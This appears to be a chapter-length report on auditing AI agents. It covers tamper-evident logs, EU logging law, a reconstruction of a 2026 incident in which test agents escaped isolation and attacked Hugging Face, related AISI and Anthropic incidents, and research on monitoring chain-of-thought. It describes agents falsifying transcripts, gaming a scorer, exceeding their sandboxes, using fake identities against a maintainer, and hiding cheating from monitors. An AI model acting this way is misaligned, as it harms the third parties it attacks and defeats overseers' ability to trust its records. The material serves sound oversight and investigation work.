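Suppose instead that the company's outside auditor received a copy of h_3 on Tuesday evening. Recomputing the chain from the altered log gives h_3′, which does not match the auditor's copy. To escape detection, the intruder would need a false entry that still leads to h_3, which the hash function makes impractical. A copy of h_2 would also expose the edit, but a copy of h_1 would not, because h_1 depends only on the first entry. So a change to entry i can be detected only if someone outside the intruder's reach holds h_i or a later hash.

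The more often the company sends hashes out, the less time an intruder has to rewrite the newest entries unnoticed. If it sends them every hour, the intruder has up to an hour. The same applies to deletion, since a log that stops after e_2 is still a valid chain, and only someone who holds h_3 can tell that an entry is missing. A mismatch doesn't reveal what the original entry was, so the company needs a second copy of the entries to recover it.

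### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

A hash chain protects an entry only after the recorder has written it, so it also preserves entries that were false to begin with. The code that produces spans often runs inside the same program as the agent, and whoever controls that program can leave out a span or invent one.

This problem is worse for agents than for most software, because many agents can run commands on the machine they work on. An agent with permission to delete files can delete its own log. It might do this because a fraudster's email told it to, or to clear disk space. Banerjee and Aarne list tamper-proof logging among the defences for AI infrastructure, and count misaligned AI agents as possible attackers alongside hostile states and insiders. The incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which the next section reconstructs, included falsified transcripts.

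The safest place to record an agent's action is in a service the agent must go through to perform it. A payment service can log each request it receives, a database can log each change, and a gateway between the agent and the model can log each model call. Each service should write its log under an account the agent cannot use. The services can send their entries to a separate store where they can add entries but not change or delete them. Different people should administer this store and run the agent.

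The agent's own trace is still useful, partly because an assessor can compare it with these other records. If the payment service logged a payment and the trace has no matching span, either the trace is incomplete or something other than the agent released the money. The bank's statement provides another check, since nobody at the company can edit the bank's copy.

### Legal duties in the European Union

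The EU's AI Act requires that systems it classes as high-risk be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, as the European Commission's *Article 12* sets out. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor how it operates. The Act specifies what the logs must contain at a minimum only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems must log at least the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

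The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep its logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws set a different period. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* sets the same minimum for providers, which supply the system. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so a company that rents a model doesn't have to produce records that only the provider holds. Financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial services law keep the logs as part of the documentation this law already requires.

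None of these duties applies yet in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

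An agent that pays suppliers' invoices is probably not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems. Even for systems on the list, Article 12 doesn't mention prompts, tool arguments or hash chains. A company could quite possibly meet the legal minimum and still be unable to explain why its agent made a particular payment.

### Privacy, volume and sampling

The text that makes a trace useful to an assessor is dangerous to store because, as OpenTelemetry warns, messages are likely to contain personal data. The payment agent's traces would hold names, bank details and whole emails, so the log might be more valuable to a thief than the database. The company can reduce this risk by keeping the text in a separate store with tighter access and putting only a reference to it in the trace. For incident reports that leave the company, Ezell and colleagues suggest redacted logs, with fuller versions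 for investigators who need them.

The company may need to delete emails for privacy, but removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. It can therefore put a hash of each email in the chain instead of the email itself. It can then delete an email when the law or its own policy requires and still verify the chain. Short or predictable text, such as an account number, needs a random value added before hashing. Otherwise, anyone could hash every possible account number until one matched. The company must delete the random value along with the text.

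Volume grows faster than one might expect, because an agent typically sends the model its whole history at each step. If each step adds k tokens and the task takes n steps, the recorded inputs come to

k × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. A task of 50 steps that adds 2,000 tokens at each step produces a history of 100,000 tokens, but the recorded inputs add up to 2.55 million. Storing each message once and referring to it afterwards avoids most of the repetition. But the software may shorten or summarise the history before sending it, so the record must still let an assessor rebuild exactly what the model received. Earlier OpenTelemetry conventions wrote a separate event for each message, and Greptime says the project dropped this because long conversations produced floods of small events that were hard to search and connect.

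Many companies save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. This works for measuring average speed, because any thousand payments will do, but it works badly for finding fraud. If a company keeps a random 1% of traces, the chance that it has none of k fraudulent payments is 0.99^k, which is 99% for one fraudulent payment and still about 61% for 50.

Choosing which traces to keep works better at the end of a task than at the start, when the software has very little information about the task. OpenTelemetry lists details that should be available at the start of model calls, such as the provider, the model and the server's address, and none of them distinguishes a fraudulent invoice from a genuine one. At the end, the company can keep every trace in which the agent paid someone, changed a record or hit an error, along with a sample of the rest. The discarded traces could still include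 an attack that only read data, so keeping every trace for a short period is safer if storage allows.

### Actions outside the record

Even a trace that nobody sampled, redacted or altered covers only the channels it was set up to record. If the payment agent can run code, a short script could send the supplier list to an outside server without calling any of the agent's named tools. The trace would show that the agent ran code, and perhaps the code itself, but not necessarily where the data went. Only a record of the machine's network connections would show that. Before concluding from a trace that the agent did nothing else, an assessor should list every way it could affect the outside world and check that each is either recorded or blocked. Static analysis of the surrounding code and a review of permissions help in making this list.

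The record, like any set of tests, also covers only situations the system has encountered. Ten thousand traces of correct payments provide little evidence about how the system would handle an attack that none of them contains, and they would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger has never appeared.

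## Reconstructing an incident from the records

The supplier fraud would leave a few dozen relevant log entries, which one person could read in an afternoon. When agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators had more than a thousand transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long.

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a target program with a known vulnerability, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart from each other and from the internet. Many got around both restrictions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated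 actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis.

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

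### Access and scope

OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They also could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Most or all of the other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

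OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the agreement limited the investigation to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. It excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. For example, it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of written reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased the rest.

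### Checking for missing transcripts

The investigators had two main sources. The first was a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised inside a software repository at OpenAI. The copy held over 70,000 messages and files. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run and including its written reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and put the traceable share at roughly 30%. It then searched the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for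 the board's location and handed over 1,196 matches, some of which the investigators already had.

The investigators drew another 100 messages and did much better. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and the responsible agent for six more, and failed on one. They conclude that the agents in their dataset account for well over 95% of the activity on the board. This is slightly more than the sample alone can prove, because identifying the agent for 99 of 100 messages gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 94.6% to almost 100%. They estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the actions themselves, and the interval around 93 in 100 runs from about 86% to 97%.

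This test starts from messages on the board, so it can't detect agents that took part without posting or that used other channels. OpenAI estimates that the board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through the repository. Some agents also passed files to each other through outside services, though the investigators think this was a small part of the total.

### Putting the actions in order

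The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. Without those, nobody could tell which agent had learned something from which. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance because it had asked its computer for the date. If an agent saw the time t₁ and then, n steps later, the time t₂, they estimated the time of step k in between as

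t = t₁ + (k / n) × (t₂ − t₁)

If an agent saw the time 14:00 and then saw 14:10 after 20 more steps, it would have taken the fifth of those steps at about 14:02:30. This estimate treats all steps as equally long, so one slow command can make it wrong.

To test the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is less informative about stretches with few of them and about the beginnings and ends of runs. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

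Dating errors can change the account of an incident. One transcript seemed to show an agent falsifying a record before the message board existed, which would mean the practice began before agents could share it there. Wijk and colleagues think it more likely that the timestamp or the order of the transcript was wrong, or that the event was not falsification.

### Searching for behaviour

The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol search the whole set twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or warning a human. For each section of the transcripts, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, checked the transcripts for context,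 and wrote up the results. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators read many messages and selected transcript passages themselves, but for some of the searches they had no time to read much of the analysis.

A search like this can easily miss behaviour that its instructions don't describe. The first search for deception missed the falsified records. The investigators found them while following up its results, and only then wrote a search for tampering.

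The investigators also linked messages to the agents that wrote and read them. Many messages made no sense alone, but the transcripts showed what the writer had just discovered and what each reader did next. This let the investigators explain why hundreds of agents changed course within hours on 11 July. The day before, one agent had found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board. Early on the 11th, the same agent found a way to extract files from Hugging Face. Another agent repeated it and posted the result, and the others dropped their projects to join in.

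### What the agents did and why

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it.

Wijk and colleagues conclude from the transcripts that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the benchmark. But within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had also read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts as well and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. Many of them could not use it, since ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to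 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer did not check transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

Some of the evidence for this motive comes from the agents' written reasoning. An AI analyst labelled the reasons that 100 agents gave as they joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' transcripts. Asked for one main reason per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and written reasoning does not always reflect an agent's actual reasons. The order of events is stronger evidence, because agents that could already produce every flag had little reason to steal answers. Even so, some agents may well have been looking for solutions,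 and the two motives are hard to separate because another agent's transcript could contain both a solution and a clue about the scorer.

The agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human about this, and none of them did.

At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, whenever agents gave a reason, it was to fool the scorer. The searches found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. In the clearest cases, agents submitted malicious changes to Hugging Face with harmless-sounding descriptions.

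### Falsified and missing records

Some of this tampering affected the investigators' own evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain entries that misstate which command an agent ran or what the command returned. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. In one, the recorded result was just the word "SPOOFTEST".

The real number is probably higher, because the search missed several cases that the investigators knew about from other sources. More careful falsification would also be harder to spot. Wijk and colleagues argue that tampering that leaves no trace is much harder than crude tests, and that they would expect to have seen attempts of intermediate difficulty. The argument is reasonable, but it depends partly on the same search that missed known cases. The investigators found no sign that agents had manipulated their written reasoning to fool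 the scorer, so they could compare what an agent planned with what its transcript recorded.

Other records were missing. Each agent worked in a container, an isolated environment that occasionally reset itself and wiped the latest part of the transcript. The investigators estimate that these resets removed the records of 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Earlier, on 6 July, while fixing a flaw that had let agents take control of the repository, OpenAI replaced the repository with a fresh copy and erased all the messages on an earlier board. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. For the rest of that earlier period, they had OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing.

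By the time OpenAI copied the main board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system it ran on and could probably have edited or deleted messages. The investigators think it unlikely that they did, because they saw agents try and fail to delete messages, but they had no transcripts from the last few days before the copy. A daily hash stored out of the agents' reach would have shown whether messages had been changed, but taking one would have required knowing that the board existed.

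At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed them, but don't know which one. Because these agents stopped when they did, the investigators can't say how they would have tried to pass their tasks.

### AI analysts that resemble the suspects

GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the analysis, had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, and the analyst's summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators asked another AI analyst to review the case, and it replied that the first one might have overstated the problem because other agents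 on the board had approved the change.

The analysts also made more ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice the missing data and expect there are other errors they never caught.

Cotra said the team did not believe Sol had deceived them but had no way to confirm this, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation".

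Some findings depend on Sol much more than others. Anyone can count the messages on the board or search the transcripts for the board's name. The figure of 700 attackers comes from one of Sol's searches, but the investigators could check it by reading a sample. The findings that agents rarely tried to deceive people, and that nobody falsified records on a large scale, depend most on Sol. They rely heavily on Sol having searched and reported little or nothing, and a model covering for the agents would have reported the same. A second search with another developer's model would have been a useful check. OpenAI could have run an open-weight model on its own machines, without sharing the transcripts.

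### OpenAI's report and the question of independence

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers a longer period and includes the company's response, which the outside investigators could not examine. Forlini (2026) sets out the sequence in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's internal monitoring tools raised an alert. The company found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

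OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) goes further and describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. One opportunity to respond earlier came on 4 July, when the agents' heavy use of the repository caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations, and approved a restart three days later.

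As Forlini points out, OpenAI's report doesn't give the prompt that the agents received and contains almost no raw evidence. Wijk and colleagues fill part of this gap. They report that the agents were instructed to use only the intended vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail, and they quote messages and reasoning that readers can judge for themselves. Agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent, because OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigation for its own report. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

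Critics objected that an investigation on these terms was not really independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, which excluded most of the agents' attacks on its own systems. It could also redact the text and refuse to invite the same people next time.

Wijk and colleagues had addressed some of this in the report. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators affected their judgement during drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions, and they describe OpenAI as very forthcoming with answers and data.

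The investigation's limited scope seems to have been a bigger problem than the redactions. The investigators could at least tell readers where OpenAI had removed something important, but they could not make up for questions they were not allowed to investigate. The extra visits also mattered a great deal. After the two planned days, the investigators had transcripts covering only about 30% of the attack, and they did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified records. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but it could have declined, and the critics are right that an independent investigation shouldn't depend on the company's willingness to do so.

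### How other incidents came to light

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran 122 attempts at hacking exercises with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse. On 28 July its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

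AISI then scanned the transcripts automatically and had experts analyse them manually. It found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

The response was fast, but the behaviour had started on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. The alert came from general network monitoring, since AISI had no monitor on the evaluation itself. If the agent had not used Tor, the incident might have gone on longer. AISI still can't tell whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people or thought they were part of the test. The evidence was mixed, even though AISI had the transcripts and far fewer of them to read than OpenAI's investigators did.

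Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), which describes incidents it found by reviewing past transcripts. In each of the three, a Claude model reached the internet during an evaluation and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

A review like this finds incidents only after the fact, and only if the transcripts still exist. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors a running model for attempts to escape a test environment. If it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. This could cut the time to detection to seconds for the behaviour it covers. But if a model with permitted internet access sent a false report through a public web form, that might not look like an escape. Detecting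 it would probably require a monitor that also checks what the model is sending and to whom.

### Finding the root cause

These investigations mostly established what the agents did and which circumstances made it more likely. In both the OpenAI and AISI incidents, some agents faced tasks that were impossible or seemed so. Forlini reports that at OpenAI, 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. But AISI found that some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks cannot be the whole explanation. Other models might give up on a hopeless task, and an investigation would have to look at training to find out why these did not.

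METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. By May 2026, it had documented 44 incidents across four large developers. The Decoder lists the access METR thinks investigators would need, and the table compares this with the access investigators had in the Hugging Face case.

| Access | What it could show | In the Hugging Face investigation |
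|---|---|---|
| Running the models in similar situations | Which circumstances bring out the behaviour | Impossible for the main model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | What happened and in what order | Nearly complete transcripts for 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | How the developer trained and tested the model | Nine researchers, mainly on the incident and the data |
| Searching the training data with classifiers | How often similar behaviour occurred in training | Out of scope |
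| Ablations, which remove part of the training data | Whether that part caused the behaviour | Out of scope |

Rerunning a model lets investigators change one circumstance at a time. For example, they could tell the agents that the scorer does not read transcripts. If far fewer agents then tampered with records or attacked other systems, the mistaken belief that the scorer reads transcripts probably contributed to the incident.

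Investigators may need many runs to see the behaviour at all. If it appears in each run with probability p, then the number of runs that gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. At those rates, investigators would need 13 runs of Mythos 5 and 104 of Sol for a 95% chance of seeing at least one unauthorised action from each model. They would need considerably more to measure whether a change in circumstances made a difference. These counts also assume that runs are independent, but some of AISI's agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. The Hugging Face attack would be harder to reproduce because it grew out of cooperation between hundreds of agents. Running a single agent many times might never reproduce it.

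Some evidence already points to training as a possible cause. OpenAI reported that unintended communication between agents rose sharply during training, according to Forlini. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took instructions from each other so readily. A classifier could search the training records for runs in which an agent cheated or used another agent's message and then received a reward. Many such runs would make training a plausible cause but would not prove it.

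An ablation would be a more direct test. Investigators would retrain the model without those runs and compare how the two versions behave. Fully retraining a large model would be extremely expensive, so they would probably repeat only one stage or use a smaller model, and the result might not carry over to the original.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. Much of this work is probably still possible for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the main model, which suggests that the weights still exist and that the company could let investigators run them.

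## Reading the model's written reasoning

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could describe the agents' goals largely because the agents had written about those goals as they worked. The payment agent's assessor has the same reason to read its written reasoning, which is often the only record that mentions a purpose. How far the assessor can rely on that reasoning depends mainly on whether the model had to write it to do the task.

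### Why hard tasks leave readable steps

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, networks that produce text one token at a time. For each token, the computation passes once through the layers, from first to last. A layer can use what the layer below it computed for earlier tokens, but the last layer's results can return to the first layer only through the text. The model picks a token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass.

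This limits how much a model can work out without writing. A network with L layers can carry out at most about L operations in sequence before it has to produce a token. Over T tokens, it can carry out up to about

L × T

operations in sequence, provided that the intermediate results pass through the text. Suppose a network has 80 layers and each step of a problem uses up four of them. It can take 20 steps that depend on each other without writing anything, but a problem with 200 such steps would force it to write some of them down.

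*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organisations, bases its argument on this limit. The text serves as working memory, so a reader who understands it sees part of the actual computation. The most serious harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, also tend to need long planning, and a model attempting one would probably have to do some of that planning in the text.

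On easier tasks, a model may still write out its reasoning, but only because of a habit learned in training. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* treats this habit as a weaker basis for monitoring than a need to write out the reasoning to do the task. The written reasoning can still expose misbehaviour that nobody would otherwise notice, but more training could change the habit without making the model worse at the task.

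Even when a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a task, only some of the computation must go through the text, and a person may not be able to follow it. Whether the model has to write at all also depends on the network's design. If developers fed the last layer's activations back into the first layer, an approach called latent reasoning, the model could take L × T steps in sequence without writing any text. Redwood Research wants outside evaluators to verify how much sequential computation companies' models can do without readable text, a quantity it calls opaque serial depth. The checks would cover unreleased models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier. Evaluators would not need to see the designs, because interviews with staff and a channel for whistleblowers could be enough.

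### How the text can mislead

The simplest failure is that the model leaves out something that influenced its decision. For example, the payment agent might release money partly because an email described the invoice as urgent, and write only that the amount and the supplier's name match. Everything it wrote would be true, but the assessor would not learn that a fraudster could make payment more likely by calling an invoice urgent.

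A model can also rationalise, meaning that it chooses an action for one reason and writes down another. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, give an example from AISI's July incident, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. They ran Mythos 5 in simulated versions of the original evaluation. It often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results.

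Someone who read only the reasoning might attribute such an attack to an honest mistake. The model's answers to direct questions make that explanation less convincing, since the model could evidently reach the right conclusion. They don't rule it out, because the answer a model gives when asked may have played no part in its work on the task. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

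Finally, the model may do the important reasoning in its layers without writing it down. The written reasoning may then be short, or it may discuss something harmless instead.

### The hint experiment

Researchers test written reasoning by planting one influence on the model and checking whether it appears in the reasoning, because there is no complete account of what the network computed to compare the reasoning with. A typical experiment has four steps.

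1. The researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the same question with a hint that points to a different option. The hint might be a remark that a professor favours option C, or a file attached to the question that appears to contain the answer key.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. They check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges that the model used the hint.

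Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so the third step needs a correction. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers switch to the hinted option and a total of 20 switch to the two other options. That is about 10 chance switches per option, so about 10 of the 200 switches to the hinted option probably had nothing to do with the hint.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this experiment with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. One hint told the model that someone had obtained the answer through unauthorised access to a system. When the models used that hint, Claude acknowledged it 41% of the time and R1 19%. The reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than the reasoning that mentioned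 it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

They also trained models in six environments that rewarded wrong answers whenever a hint pointed to them. The models learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

The 25% figure shows how little an assessor can conclude from silence. Suppose the assessor thinks it 50% likely that a hint influenced a particular answer, and the model never mentions a hint it did not use. If the reasoning contains no mention of the hint, the probability falls only to

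0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 43%

An explicit mention would, on the same assumptions, settle the question.

These models are old, and the experiment also makes written reasoning look less informative than it would be on many real tasks. Copying a professor's answer takes almost no computation, so the models didn't need to write about it. In August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with some hints that were harder to use, such as ones the model first had to decode. With these harder hints, the reasoning nearly always showed that the model was using the hint. Both results fit the distinction between necessity and propensity, and together they suggest that written reasoning is much better evidence of a complicated plan than of a simple bias.

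### From faithfulness to monitorability

Faithful reasoning reflects what actually produced the output, but an assessor often needs less than that. To stop a fraud, a monitor only needs to be able to tell from the available evidence that the agent is about to do something it shouldn't. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability in similar terms, as the degree to which someone can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

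Written reasoning can help a monitor even when it is not faithful. If the payment agent writes "the supplier sounds trustworthy, so I'll skip the phone call", the stated reason may be a rationalisation, but a monitor can still catch the skipped call. A faithful record of a long calculation, on the other hand, could be too technical for the monitor to follow.

OpenAI researchers set out to measure monitorability in *Monitoring Monitorability*, published in December 2025. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which fall into three types.

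| Type | What the researchers do | What the monitor must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change something in the input that alters the model's behaviour, such as adding a hint | Whether the change influenced the model |
| Process | Set a problem that the model can solve in more than one way | Which way the model took |
| Outcome-property | Set a task whose result may have some property, such as cheating | Whether the result has that property |

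The hint experiment is an example of the first type. For the third, researchers can give an agent an ordinary main task and a secret harmful one, then check whether it completed the harmful one.

The score multiplies two shares:

score = (share of real cases flagged) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A monitor that flags 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases, and one that flags cases at random scores at most 0.25 on average. A monitor therefore can't score well just by flagging or clearing nearly everything. The score depends on both the model and the monitor, so a low score may mean that the model's reasoning leaves out relevant information or that the monitor interprets it poorly.

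The main result was that monitors did better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only the actions. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes the leading models of the time as "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable". Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, so developers can choose the smaller model if they accept more computation for each answer.

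Monitors could also improve without any change to the model they were watching. A weak monitor caught more when it used more computation on each case, and the extra computation helped more if the monitor could read the reasoning. Asking the model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the replies also helped. The payment agent's assessor could easily try this by asking the agent, before it releases a large sum, where it got the account number.

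Measurements like these show how often a model used as a monitor catches sabotage, which could also help people decide how much monitoring a powerful agent needs, and what kind. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes that AI companies, governments and other organisations already use models as monitors.

### Training can remove the sign and leave the behaviour

Penalising a model in training for reasoning such as "I'll make the tests pass without fixing the bug" can produce a model that cheats without writing about it, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward.

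Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 1 whenever its program passes the tests. On a hard task, an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time and cheating always succeeds. The developer then subtracts 0.8 from the reward whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in the reasoning.

| Behaviour | Average reward before the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
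| Cheating, with the plan written out | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Cheating, with no plan in the text | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Honest work now earns more reward than open cheating, as the developer intended, but silent cheating earns more than either. If the agent can't cheat without writing out a plan, silent cheating (the third row) is unavailable, and the penalty pushes the agent towards honest work. The more a model can do without writing out its reasoning, the more tasks there are on which the penalty trains it to hide its cheating.

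In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied an agent that learned to cheat on coding tasks, for instance by making a program exit before the tests could fail. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning caught 95% of the cases, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. When the researchers penalized reasoning that revealed its intention to cheat, the agent kept cheating but eventually stopped revealing it, and the monitor that read its reasoning missed most of the cases.

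Developers can avoid this effect by using the reasoning only to detect problems and then fixing whatever rewarded cheating, such as a faulty test. But this could mean forgoing process supervision, which rewards good steps as well as good final answers. According to *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, process supervision may make models safer but may also require training the reasoning text. The Forum accepts that future research could favour process supervision even if it makes the reasoning harder to monitor.

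Leaving the reasoning alone may not preserve it either. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, examines two abilities that bear on monitoring: how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, and how well it controls what its reasoning contains. The first improves as the base model, the network before any further training, gets better at predicting text. Researchers measure this with perplexity:

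perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Lowering perplexity is a basic aim of training, so models get better at unwritten reasoning without anyone intending it. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect.

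Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase the second ability, a model's control over its reasoning. As recently as March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported little such control in leading models and described this as a welcome safeguard. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

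### The forecast in "Loss of Oversight"

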